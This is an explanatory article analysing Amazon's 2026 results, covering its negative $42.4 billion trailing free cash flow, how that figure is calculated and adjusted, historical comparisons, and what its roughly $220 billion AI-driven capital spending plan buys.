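# Amazon's negative free cash flow and $220 billion capital spending plan in 2026

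## Amazon's businesses and its third-quarter 2026 results

Amazon.com, Inc. is an American company based in Seattle. It sells goods online and in shops, handles other merchants' sales for a fee, sells advertising and rents out computing power. In its third-quarter results, published on 29 October, Amazon (2026) reported sales of $201.9 billion for the three months to 30 September and the fastest growth of its cloud unit in nearly five years. It also reported free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after paying for buildings and equipment, of minus $42.4 billion over the previous twelve months. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, largely on data centers for artificial intelligence (AI).

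### Three segments

Amazon reports sales and profit separately for three segments. North America and International are the consumer business, split by geography. The third is Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power, storage and AI services to other organisations.

In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) also split sales by type: $70.4 billion from its own online stores, $46.8 billion in commissions, shipping and other fees from independent merchants, $19.8 billion from advertising, $13.7 billion from subscriptions such as Prime, $5.8 billion from physical stores and $1.8 billion from everything else. These six categories add up to the combined sales of the two consumer segments, North America and International. Advertising is therefore part of those segments' sales, so slower advertising growth reduces their growth.

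Operating income is sales minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and any gains or losses on investments. Operating margin is operating income as a share of sales.

| Segment, third quarter 2026 | Sales | Change on a year earlier | Operating income | Operating income a year earlier | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | $112.9bn | +6% | $8.7bn | $4.8bn | 7.7% |
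| International | $43.1bn | +5% | $1.6bn | $1.2bn | 3.7% |
| AWS | $46.0bn | +39% | $17.8bn | $11.4bn | 38.6% |
| Total | $201.9bn | +12% | $28.1bn | $17.4bn | 13.9% |

AWS brought in 23% of Amazon's sales and 63% of its operating income. AWS's operating income rose 55% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

The 13.9% margin is the highest Amazon has ever reported, up from 13.7% in the previous quarter. The increase came from a shift in sales toward AWS, which has a much higher margin than the consumer segments and whose share of sales rose from 21% to 23%. Margins fell in every segment, from 7.9% to 7.7% in North America, from 4.1% to 3.7% in International and from 39.4% to 38.6% in AWS.

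Operating income rose 61% from a year earlier, from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion, but the 2025 figure was unusually low. Amazon (2025) had deducted $2.5 billion that quarter for a legal settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, and $1.8 billion for severance pay. Without those two charges, operating income would have been $21.7 billion, and the rise to $28.1 billion would have been a little under 30%. North America's operating income rose from $4.8 billion to $8.7 billion, but the 2025 figure would have been $7.3 billion without the settlement.

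In July, Amazon issued guidance, a forecast of its own results, for third-quarter sales of $197 billion to $202 billion and operating income of $22.5 billion to $26.5 billion. Sales were just below the top of the range, and operating income was $1.6 billion above the top of its range. In the last quarter of 2025, sales were $213.4 billion, just above the guidance maximum of $213.0 billion. Two quarters are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are consistent with Amazon setting ranges it expects to meet. The guidance also assumes no new acquisitions, restructurings or legal settlements, and events of this kind lowered results in the 2025 quarter.

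Analysts had expected third-quarter sales of $202.2 billion and earnings of $1.97 per share, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026), but Amazon reported $201.9 billion and $1.89. Its guidance for fourth-quarter operating income was also below analysts' estimates.

### Prime Day and the sales comparison

Prime Day is Amazon's yearly sale for subscribers to Prime, its membership programme. In 2025 it was in July, so all of its sales counted towards the third quarter. In 2026 Amazon moved it to June in most large countries, and those sales counted towards the second quarter. Comparing either quarter with the same quarter of 2025 therefore means comparing a period that includes the event with one that doesn't.

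The timing of Prime Day had a large effect on reported growth. Total sales grew 20% in the second quarter and 12% in the third. Amazon estimates that the timing reduced third-quarter growth by about 4 percentage points, which would make underlying growth about 16%. Combining the two quarters gives a similar figure without relying on Amazon's estimate, because the combined period includes Prime Day in both years. Sales for April to September rose 15.7%, from $347.9 billion in 2025 to $402.5 billion in 2026. In North America alone, the increase over those six months was 11%, compared with the 6% in the table.

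The swing is clearest in Amazon's own online stores, where sales rose 15% in the second quarter and only 2% in the third. That was the slowest growth since early 2023, according to 鲍 (2026) in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

Year-over-year growth in Amazon's advertising revenue, excluding changes in exchange rates, was 22% in each of the four quarters to March 2026. It then rose to 26% in the second quarter and fell to 12% in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*). Amazon attributed the drop to timing, mainly that of Prime Day but also "a couple other timing factors" that it did not name. Growth over the two quarters combined was about 18%, well above 12% but below the earlier 22%, so Prime Day explains most of the drop but probably not all of it.

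### One machine in three statements

A company's accounts consist mainly of three statements. The income statement subtracts a period's costs from its sales to show a profit or loss. The cash flow statement shows the money that came in and went out over the same period. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and what it owes on a single day, and the difference belongs to its owners.

Suppose a print shop opens with $100,000 of its owner's money. On the first day, the shop pays $60,000 in cash for a printing machine that should last six years. Each year it takes in $50,000 from customers and pays $25,000 for wages and paper, all in cash. This example ignores tax.

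| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Income statement** | | |
| Sales | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Wages and paper | −$25,000 | −$25,000 |
| Depreciation of the machine | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Profit | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| **Cash flow statement** | | |
| Cash from operations | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Purchase of the machine | −$60,000 | none |
| Change in cash | −$35,000 | +$25,000 |
| **Balance sheet at year end** | | |
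| Cash | $65,000 | $90,000 |
| Machine | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Total, all belonging to the owner | $115,000 | $130,000 |

The owner pays the full $60,000 in year 1, and the cash flow statement records all of it that year. The income statement spreads the cost over the six years of use, at $10,000 a year, and this yearly charge is called depreciation. On the balance sheet at the end of year 1, the shop has $35,000 less cash than it started with, but it also has a machine valued at $50,000. The owner is therefore $15,000 better off, which equals the profit on the income statement.

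In year 1 the shop makes a profit but ends up with less cash than before. In year 2 the business is unchanged, but cash rises by more than the profit. Over the full six years, profit and cash flow both total $90,000, because six profits of $15,000 equal six cash receipts of $25,000 minus $60,000 for the machine. The two measures differ only in timing, provided that the machine lasts six years and customers keep coming.

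Amazon's cash flow statement instead starts with profit and reverses every item that involved no cash. For the print shop, adding the $10,000 of depreciation back to the $15,000 profit gives the same $25,000 of cash from operations.

### Why net income fell

Net income is the profit left for shareholders after interest, tax, and investment gains and losses. Amazon's net income fell slightly, from $21.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $20.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even though operating income rose by more than $10 billion. This was mainly because the 2025 quarter included a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Amazon's investments in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models.

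Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and has committed up to $15 billion more, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). When Anthropic's value rises, Amazon can record an increase in the value of its holding as income without receiving any money. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon had $17.4 billion of operating income and $10.7 billion of non-operating income, mostly from the Anthropic gain. After subtracting $6.9 billion of tax and a small further item, its net income was $21.2 billion.

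Excluding the $9.5 billion gain from the third quarter of 2025, net income rose by nearly half, from roughly $14 billion in that quarter to $20.7 billion in the same quarter of 2026. This rough estimate applies the 2025 quarter's overall tax rate of about 25% to the gain. It does not adjust for the special charges of 2025 or for any investment gains or losses in the 2026 quarter.

The second quarter of 2026 is a more extreme example, with net income of $62.6 billion on operating income of only $27.5 billion. Net income was so much higher because Amazon also had $53.4 billion of other income, mostly from Anthropic. Little if any of this was cash, so Amazon subtracted it from net income when calculating cash from operations, which was $45.4 billion. In the third quarter, net income fell by two thirds while operating income rose. Operating income is therefore the better guide to how Amazon's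 businesses are doing.

### Trailing twelve months and run rate

Amazon gives its headline cash figures for the trailing twelve months, the sum of the latest four quarters. The figures in its October results cover October 2025 through September 2026.

Adding up cash flow over twelve months evens out the seasons. Amazon's operations brought in $54.5 billion of cash in the last quarter of 2025, which includes Christmas, and $26.0 billion in the next quarter, but this drop doesn't mean the business halved. Every twelve-month sum includes one holiday season, so the sums can be compared with each other. They are slow to reflect changes, however, because three of the four quarters come from earlier reports.

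Changes in the date of Prime Day can still distort twelve-month comparisons. The twelve months to June 2026 included two Prime Days in most large countries, one in July 2025 and one in June 2026. The twelve months to September 2025 and to September 2026 each included one, so the October figures allow a fair comparison. Sales rose 15% between those periods, from $691 billion to about $797 billion.

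Run rate is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four, or what a year's revenue would be if every quarter matched that one. AWS sold $45.98 billion in the third quarter, so Amazon reported a run rate of $184 billion near the top of its release. AWS's actual sales over the twelve months to September were $161 billion. Because AWS is growing so fast, the run rate is arguably closer to its present size, but AWS has not yet earned that much in a year. The method works badly for a seasonal business. Amazon's total sales in the last quarter of 2025, multiplied by four, come to $854 billion, while its sales for the whole of that year were $717 billion.

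Amazon's October results showed a record operating margin in the third quarter and a large outflow of cash over the past four quarters. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) describes investors who worried about the outflow despite strong growth at AWS. The contrast remains when profit and cash flow are measured over the same period. From October 2025 to September 2026, Amazon's operating income was about $104 billion and its operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion. The print shop also had a profit and a shrinking bank balance in its first year. Its owner bought one machine and then collected cash from it for years, whereas Amazon's purchases of property and equipment were $94.8 billion higher than in the twelve months before.

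## Free cash flow and how it reached minus $42.4 billion

A company with positive free cash flow can use it to repay debt, buy other businesses or pay its shareholders. If free cash flow is negative, the company has to draw on its savings or raise money from outside.

US accounting rules do not define free cash flow, so companies can calculate it differently. Amazon (2026) attached an exhibit on its use of measures outside those rules when it filed its 2025 results with the US securities regulator.

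### Amazon's formula

In its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Amazon (2026) defined the measure in a footnote. As a formula:

Free cash flow = operating cash flow − net purchases of property and equipment

Operating cash flow is the same as cash from operations in the print shop's accounts. Net purchases are what Amazon pays for property and equipment, minus what it receives from property sales and incentives. In the twelve months to September 2026, operating cash flow was $168.3 billion and free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, so net purchases must have been $210.7 billion.

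| Twelve months to September ($bn) | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 130.7 | 168.3 | +37.6 |
| Net purchases | 115.9 | 210.7 | +94.8 |
| Free cash flow | 14.8 | −42.4 | −57.2 |

Amazon's operating cash flow rose 29% from a year earlier, but its purchases of property and equipment, mostly for AI, rose 82%. Those purchases grew by about $2.50 for each extra dollar of operating cash.

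The treatment of sales and incentives makes a modest difference to free cash flow, which was minus $7.6 billion in the twelve months to June 2026. If Amazon had subtracted its purchases in full, without first deducting the $4.0 billion it received from sales and incentives, the figure would have been minus $11.6 billion.

Amazon's June accounts show that operating cash flow over those twelve months was $40.3 billion higher than a year before. Nearly all of the increase came from a $17.5 billion rise in operating income, a $16.6 billion rise in depreciation and similar charges, and a $5.2 billion fall in income tax paid. Before depreciation, operating profit grew by about $34 billion, nearly twice the growth in operating income. Operating cash flow excludes the cost of buying equipment, so it tends to look good at a company that buys machines and rents them out. Free cash flow subtracts that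 cost, but all at once rather than over the life of the machines.

### Two years of decline

Free cash flow over the trailing twelve months has fallen in each of the last eight quarters.

| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Net purchases ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 112.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| December 2024 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 38.2 |
| March 2025 | 113.9 | 88.0 | 25.9 |
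| June 2025 | 121.1 | 103.0 | 18.2 |
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Over the two years, operating cash flow rose by half and net purchases more than tripled. Free cash flow fell more slowly in the second half of 2025 because operating cash flow was growing almost as fast, in dollars, as purchases. Amazon (2026) still reported positive free cash flow of $1.2 billion in its first-quarter results. Free cash flow fell by $34.8 billion from June to September 2026, more than it had fallen over the whole year before that.

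### The third quarter alone

The twelve-month total to September 2026 no longer includes the third quarter of 2025, when free cash flow was $1.3 billion. Subtracting the figures for the next three quarters, which are in Amazon's accounts, from the twelve-month totals gives the figures for the third quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Net purchases ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) |
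|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 35.5 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| Q4 2025 | 54.5 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| Q1 2026 | 26.0 | 43.2 | −17.2 |
| Q2 2026 | 45.4 | 53.1 | −7.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |

About four fifths of the year's outflow therefore came in its last three months. The $42.4 billion of operating cash in the bottom row matches the yearly outflow only by chance. Amazon's earnings calls support the subtraction. Reported capital spending was $75.9 billion for the third quarter, and MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives $43.2 billion for the first.

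Multiplying minus $33.5 billion by four would not give Amazon's yearly rate, because its operating cash flow is seasonal. Amazon collects from holiday shoppers in December and pays many of its suppliers in the new year, so the amount it owed suppliers rose by $11.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and fell by $8.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Purchases are uneven too. Amazon spent $172.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so its plan for about $220 billion leaves roughly $48 billion for the last quarter, far less than the $75.9 billion it spent in the third. If Amazon keeps to that plan and its operating cash flow in the last quarter matches the $54.5 billion of a year earlier, free cash flow for calendar 2026 will be about minus $52 billion. If operating cash flow is 29% higher than a year earlier, free cash flow will be about minus $36 billion. The $220 billion is approximate,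 and spending a few billion dollars more would lower both estimates.

Part of the third-quarter jump in purchases was probably payment for equipment that had arrived earlier. Free cash flow counts a purchase when Amazon pays, which may be months after delivery. According to a note to Amazon's cash flow statement, the value of property and equipment it had received but not yet paid for grew by $5.3 billion in the last quarter of 2025, $9.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $10.7 billion in the second. Adding those amounts to net purchases gives a rough measure of what arrived in each quarter: $43.8 billion, $53.2 billion and $63.8 billion. Deliveries were rising by about $10 billion a quarter. Another rise of that size would put third-quarter deliveries at about $74 billion, close to the $75.9 billion that Amazon paid. On this reading, deliveries kept rising at a steady pace, and payments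 jumped in the third quarter because they were catching up with growth that the earlier free cash flow figures had partly missed.

### Profit, free cash flow and the bank balance

D'Innocenzio's report on the October results called the outflow a "free cash flow loss". The phrase is easy to misread, because Amazon had net income of about $135 billion over the same twelve months. Even without the gains on Anthropic, net income would have been well above zero.

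Negative free cash flow doesn't mean the bank balance fell, either. The print shop's free cash flow in year 1 was minus $35,000. If the owner had borrowed the $60,000 for the machine, free cash flow would have been the same, but the shop's cash would have gone up by $25,000.

Amazon's own figures moved in opposite directions in each of the last two years ending in June. In this table, the rows from free cash flow through exchange rates add up to the change in cash.

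| Twelve months to June ($bn) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 70.6 | 135.3 |
| | | |
| Free cash flow | 18.2 | −7.6 |
| Acquisitions and stakes in other companies | −4.8 | −42.0 |
| Tradable securities, sales less purchases | −15.8 | −5.8 |
| Borrowing less repayments | −8.7 | +75.2 |
| Effect of exchange rates | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Change in cash | −10.2 | +19.5 |

In the first of these years, free cash flow was positive, but cash fell by $10.2 billion, mainly because Amazon moved money into securities it could later sell. In the second, free cash flow was negative, but cash rose by $19.5 billion because Amazon issued bonds. The change in Amazon's cash balance is therefore not a reliable guide to its free cash flow.

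The outflow is still a risk, because Amazon has spent the money and has to earn it back from the equipment. If it doesn't, Amazon will record the loss later, through depreciation or by writing down the equipment's value.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers operations and purchases of property. Amazon can commit money in other ways, and several of them have grown.

Free cash flow leaves out the main part of what Amazon pays on finance leases, which are rental contracts that work much like buying on credit. Amazon uses the equipment for most of its life and pays in instalments, and accounting rules treat the main part of each instalment as repayment of a loan. In the twelve months to June 2026, Amazon repaid $1.6 billion on finance leases and $0.3 billion on similar contracts called financing obligations. Subtracting both lowers free cash flow for that period from minus $7.6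 billion to minus $9.5 billion. If repayments stayed at that level, the same subtraction would lower the September figure from minus $42.4 billion to about minus $44.3 billion.

Amazon used to publish this adjustment itself. Its results for the third quarter of 2024 gave free cash flow of $47.7 billion, or $44.9 billion after lease repayments. A year earlier, the figures were $21.4 billion and $15.9 billion, so repayments reduced the total by about a quarter. Amazon also published a version that treated equipment on finance leases as though it had bought it, which came to $46.1 billion in 2024. Neither measure appears in its results for the second quarter of 2026, but the omission makes little difference because repayments have fallen to $1.9 billion.

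Operating leases, which are closer to ordinary renting, matter more. Amazon paid $15.5 billion in rent on them in the twelve months to June 2026, which is already deducted from operating cash flow. But it also took on new operating leases for assets worth $24.9 billion, mostly to be paid for in later years, and $4.0 billion of new finance leases. Counting both kinds of new lease as purchases, and adding back the rent to avoid counting it twice, gives free cash flow of roughly minus $21 billion. At the end of 2025, Amazon had also committed to $96.4 billion of payments on leases that had not yet begun.

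The largest item left out of free cash flow is the $42.0 billion Amazon spent on acquisitions and stakes in other companies, up from $4.8 billion the year before. Amazon's total investment in Anthropic, about $18 billion according to the filing that Herrera describes, can account for less than half of that. There is a reasonable case for leaving stakes out, since Amazon may be able to sell them, while a half-finished data center is much harder to sell. But Anthropic is a large AWS customer, so the stake and the data centers are partly the same bet.

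Free cash flow also leaves out pay in shares. Amazon gave employees shares worth $19.3 billion over the twelve months, by its own accounting. This uses no cash, but it costs existing shareholders, who each then own a smaller part of the company.

The table makes each adjustment separately.

| Free cash flow, twelve months to June ($bn) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's definition | 18.2 | −7.6 |
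| After repayments on finance leases and financing obligations | 15.9 | −9.5 |
| Counting new leases as purchases, adding back rent | 13.3 | −21.0 |
| After pay in shares | −2.4 | −26.9 |
| After the increase in unpaid equipment | 12.8 | −36.9 |
| After acquisitions and stakes | 13.4 | −49.6 |

All five adjustments make the 2026 figure worse. The adjustment for unpaid equipment seems the most useful for judging the trend, because it covers bills Amazon must pay soon and would have warned in June of what came in September.

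Someone who favours the spending could adjust free cash flow upward, because Amazon's formula subtracts all purchases, including those that expand the business. If depreciation and similar charges, at $75.2 billion, roughly represent the cost of replacing what wears out, Amazon would have had about $86 billion left over without any expansion. That estimate is probably too high, because depreciation reflects the prices and quantities of past years, and Amazon now has far more equipment to replace. The estimate also assumes that AWS could have stopped expanding and kept its customers, which is doubtful.

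### Bezos's letter of 2004

Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and ran it until 2021, devoted most of his shareholder letter for 2004 to free cash flow. He called free cash flow per share the financial measure Amazon most wanted to raise over the long term. He reasoned that a share is worth the present value of a company's future cash flows, which is their value today after allowing for the wait. Earnings do not capture this, because a company can increase them by spending more on equipment than the equipment is worth.

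Bezos illustrated the point with an imaginary transport company. It buys a machine for $160 million that lasts four years and carries 100,000 passengers a year at $1,000 each. Running costs are $500 a passenger, so the machine brings in $50 million of cash a year. Depreciation is $40 million a year, which leaves earnings of $10 million. Encouraged by this, the company doubles its number of machines every year.

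| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in use | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | |
| Earnings | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 150 |
| Operating cash flow | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 750 |
| Purchases | 160 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |
| Free cash flow | −110 | −60 | −120 | −240 | −530 |

The company's earnings double each year, but it uses up $530 million. Amazon in 2026 similarly has record operating profit, fast growth and a widening outflow. Free cash flow per share, Bezos's preferred measure, fell from about $1.35 in the year to September 2025 to about minus $3.85 a year later. The later figure uses the number of shares and stock awards in June 2026.

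The letter does not rule out negative free cash flow, though. If the transport company stopped buying machines after year 4, those it already had would bring in another $850 million before they wore out, and the company would end $320 million ahead. The problem is that each machine returns only about 9.6% a year on its cost, too little for investors who could earn, say, 12% elsewhere, so growing means putting more money into a poor investment.

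If each machine brought in $70 million a year instead of $50 million, the return would be excellent, at about 27% a year. Free cash flow would still be negative in all four years, at minus $90 million, minus $20 million, minus $40 million and minus $80 million. While a company is expanding this quickly, the sign of its free cash flow doesn't show whether its investments are good. That depends on how much cash each machine brings in and how long it lasts, and Amazon publishes neither figure for its AI data centers.

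### The outflow of 2021 and 2022

Amazon's free cash flow was last negative after the Covid-19 pandemic. Online orders had surged, and Amazon roughly doubled its warehouse and delivery network in two years to keep up. Growth in orders then slowed, leaving it with more space and staff than it needed just as wages, fuel and shipping became more expensive.

| Year | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Net purchases ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) |
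|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 66.1 | 35.0 | 31.0 |
| 2021 | 46.3 | 55.4 | −9.1 |
| 2022 | 46.8 | 58.3 | −11.6 |
| 2023 | 84.9 | 48.1 | 36.8 |

Free cash flow reached its low point, minus $23.5 billion, in the twelve months to June 2022. By September 2023 it had recovered to $21.4 billion. Most of the recovery came from operating cash flow, which rose by $38 billion in 2023 as Amazon cut costs and filled its warehouses. The rest came from a $10 billion cut in purchases.

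The outflow was 4.8% of sales at the low point in 2022 and is a similar 5.3% now. Both outflows followed a rush to build for demand that Amazon expected to last. The earlier one shows that a large outflow can reverse within about a year, even when the company has built too much.

The causes are more favourable to Amazon now than in 2021, when the business was weakening as spending rose. Operating cash fell by about $20 billion that year, and purchases rose by about the same amount. In the year to September 2026 operating cash rose by $37.6 billion, so higher purchases explain the whole decline in free cash flow. Operating cash now covers 80% of purchases, compared with 60% at the low point in 2022.

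Returning to positive free cash flow looks harder this time. In 2023 Amazon could spend less and grow into warehouses it already had, which remain useful for decades. AI chips age much faster, so idle ones would lose much of their value before demand caught up. Amazon also expects capital spending to rise significantly again in 2027, according to 鲍.

Amazon's management prefers a comparison with the early years of AWS. In a letter to shareholders on Amazon's website, Andy Jassy, the chief executive, recalls that rapid growth at AWS raised capital spending and reduced free cash flow. At a planning meeting in 2014, one senior leader asked, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?" AWS now earns most of Amazon's operating income, so the spending paid off. But the example is weaker evidence about the current spending than it sounds, because Jassy chose it after its success was known. Amazon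 also invested in expanding its warehouses, and in that case it overestimated demand.

Purchases are likely to rise, so free cash flow can recover only if operating cash grows. If purchases stayed at $210.7 billion a year, operating cash would have to grow 25% to cover them, slightly less than it grew in the latest year. If purchases rose by 20%, operating cash would have to grow 50%.

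## Capital expenditure and what the $220 billion buys

Capital expenditure (capex) is money spent on assets that last more than a year. The print shop's $60,000 machine was capex, while its wages and paper were running costs. At Amazon, data centers, servers and warehouses count as capex, but the electricity and staff that run them do not. The $220 billion in Amazon's plan for 2026 is what the company calls "cash capex" on its earnings calls, meaning the net purchases in its free cash flow formula.

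### How the plan grew

In October 2025 Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion that year and more in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). It spent $128.3 billion in 2025. In February 2026 Amazon forecast about $200 billion for 2026, citing AI, chips, robotics and low earth orbit satellites. It raised the forecast to about $220 billion in July. Analysts had expected $206.1 billion, according to Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla's *Amazon postQ* (2026).

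Amazon kept the $220 billion figure in October. Jassy also told investors to expect "meaningfully more in 2027" (quoted in Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

At $220 billion, capex would be 71% higher than in 2025. After the July results, analysts expected 2026 sales of $829 billion, so capex would equal about 27% of sales, up from 18% in 2025.

"Meaningfully more" does not specify an amount. Amazon was equally vague in October 2025 about its 2026 spending, and its first plan for 2026 turned out to be 56% above its 2025 spending. Another 56% rise would mean about $343 billion in 2027, while a 20% rise would mean $264 billion. If Amazon spent as much in every quarter of 2027 as it did in the third quarter of 2026, the total would be $304 billion. Millward says Amazon has planned its capex for the next eight to ten quarters, so it presumably has an unpublished figure for 2027.

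Amazon may be able to cut its spending more freely than the size of the plan suggests. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first-quarter filing with the US securities regulator, lists $19.1 billion of unconditional purchase obligations for the last nine months of the year. That sum covers energy, video, music and software as well as equipment. At the time, Amazon planned to spend about $157 billion on property and equipment in those nine months. The list excludes open orders that Amazon can generally cancel, and most of the planned equipment was probably on such orders or had already arrived but not been paid for. Cancelling would still be costly where customers have signed contracts for the capacity.

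### Dearer memory

Memory chips hold the data that processors work on, and AI servers need a lot of them. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon to boost spending on AI and other technology by $20 billion* that Jassy named their higher cost as the main reason for the July increase. Gerut (2026) gives the same reason in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. Sapariya and colleagues instead report that management attributed the higher spending mainly to AI infrastructure, including data centers, servers and networking equipment. The accounts are compatible because memory goes into servers. AI infrastructure explains the large total, while memory prices better explain why the forecast rose by $20 billion between February and July.

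Amazon is a customer of Kioxia, a Japanese memory maker, under a contract lasting several years. From July to September, Kioxia's sales were 2.48 trillion yen, about five and a half times the figure a year earlier, and its operating profit was about 80% of sales. 卜 (2026), in *铠侠Q3营业利润环比飙升57%，资本开支大幅不及预期*, attributes the latest quarter's growth to both higher prices and larger shipments.

Kioxia makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. AI chips also need faster working memory from other manufacturers, so Kioxia's prices are only a partial guide to Amazon's costs. Shortages extend beyond flash. Intel, which makes processors, said a lack of memory and other components had held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

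Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 is $91.7 billion higher than its 2025 spending. If memory was the main reason Amazon added $20 billion to the plan in July, at least $10 billion of that addition presumably pays for higher prices. If memory was the only reason, Amazon will get for $220 billion what it had expected to get for $200 billion. On these assumptions, between $72 billion and $82 billion of the increase since 2025 buys additional assets, and the rest covers higher prices.

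Even the lower figure may be too high, because the February plan could already have allowed for some increase in memory prices. Higher memory prices affect the return on the spending because a server with more expensive memory does the same work as before. AWS earns more from it only if it can charge customers more.

Prices may rise more slowly from here. Kioxia expects its sales and operating profit in the last quarter of 2026 to be almost the same as in the third, but this is weak evidence about prices because the forecast also reflects a less favourable exchange rate.

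### What the money buys

Amazon says most of the $220 billion is for AWS. Its forecast does not break down the AWS spending between buildings and computers, or the rest between warehouses, robots and satellites.

Two sets of figures give a rough idea of AWS's share of capex. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts AWS's third-quarter capex at $51.1 billion and Amazon's total at $78.7 billion, including finance leases. That is 65%, but the paper gives the share as over 73%, which would imply a total of about $70 billion. The growth rates are also hard to reconcile. If AWS's capex rose 18% from the second quarter and Amazon's rose 44%, spending outside AWS must have jumped from about $11 billion to about $28 billion in three months, which is unlikely. The AWS figure may include equipment when it arrives, and the company figure when Amazon pays for it.

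The balance sheet gives a higher share. AWS's property and equipment grew from $190 billion to $223 billion in the first quarter, according to Gerut, while Amazon's total grew from $357.0 billion to $397.5 billion. AWS accounted for about 82% of that growth. This measure is also imperfect, because both figures are after depreciation. If AWS's share of the year's spending is between 65% and 82%, it will receive roughly $145 billion to $180 billion of the $220 billion.

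That money pays for land, power supply, buildings, servers, chips and networking gear. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that about 65% of its spending on computing infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. If AWS's split is similar, it will spend roughly $95 billion to $115 billion on servers and networking equipment in 2026 and $50 billion to $65 billion on land, buildings and power. Amazon's split could differ, for instance if it leases more of its buildings.

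Power is a common measure of data center capacity because it limits how many chips a site can run. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Jassy's letter to shareholders, and expects to double its total 2025 capacity by the end of 2027.

AWS was installing an AI accelerator, a chip designed for AI calculations, about every 14 seconds in October. At that pace it would install nearly 570,000 a quarter. Dividing Fitzgerald's $51.1 billion by that number gives about $90,000 of AWS capex per accelerator. This amount also includes the building, power and network around each accelerator, ordinary servers, and data centers that will open later, so it is far from the price of a chip alone.

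Some of those accelerators are Trainium chips, which Amazon designs itself, along with Graviton, a processor for general computing. Most AI companies have bought their accelerators from Nvidia, whose prices include its profit. By designing its own chips, Amazon can avoid paying that profit and get more computing from the same capex. In the shareholder letter, Jassy says he expects Trainium to save "tens of billions of capex dollars per year" once Amazon uses it at scale. The saving is measured against chips Amazon would otherwise have bought, so outsiders can't check it. Amazon reportedly plans to sell Trainium outside AWS from late 2027. Chips made for sale would count as inventory, which affects operating cash flow, rather than capex.

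Spending outside AWS includes warehouses and the machines in them. Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, and in 2026 it doubled its number of robotic arms. It has also committed over $4 billion to expanding deliveries in rural America, which would be less than 2% of 2026 capex even if Amazon spent it all that year.

The plan also covers satellites for Amazon Leo, a network that will provide internet access from low earth orbit. Amazon had put more than 200 satellites into space by the time of Jassy's letter and planned to launch a few thousand more. Capex excludes some of Leo's costs. Amazon records its deposits for rocket launches as an operating expense when each launch takes place, so they reduce its profit immediately. In April, it also agreed to buy Globalstar, a satellite company, for about $10.9 billion including debt, which is not part of the $220 billion.

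Capex also leaves out leased data centers. Jassy said in October that most of AWS's capacity is "either owned or long-leased". Amazon's commitments on leases that had not yet begun rose by about $10 billion in the first quarter, to $106.3 billion. Those leases cover warehouses and offices as well as data centers, but they still mean that capex understates the expansion.

### Why the money leaves before capacity opens

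AWS typically pays for land, power, buildings and equipment 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers, depending on the component, according to Jassy's letter. The site and power connection come first and can take the longest to arrange, followed by construction. AWS can wait to buy servers and chips until the building is nearly ready, so they spend less time idle.

Rapid growth widens the gap between spending and revenue. Suppose a company pays for each building a year before it opens, and for the servers in the year it opens. Suppose also that the building accounts for 35% of the cost and the servers for 65%, which are Alphabet's proportions.

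| Opens this year | Opens next year | Servers paid for this year | Buildings paid for this year | Capex this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $10bn | $6.5bn | $3.5bn | $10.0bn |
| $10bn | $14bn | $6.5bn | $4.9bn | $11.4bn |
| $10bn | nothing | $6.5bn | nothing | $6.5bn |

The same amount of capacity opens this year in all three rows, but capex ranges from $6.5 billion to $11.4 billion depending on the plans for next year. In the second row, 43% of the year's spending goes to buildings that earn nothing until the following year. A company can therefore improve its free cash flow quickly by ending its expansion, but it will grow more slowly later.

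Jassy expects much of AWS's 2026 capex to bring in revenue in 2027 and 2028. This implies that AWS's 39% growth in the third quarter came largely from equipment it had paid for earlier, and that the returns on most of the 2026 spending are not yet known.

### The missing fourth quarter

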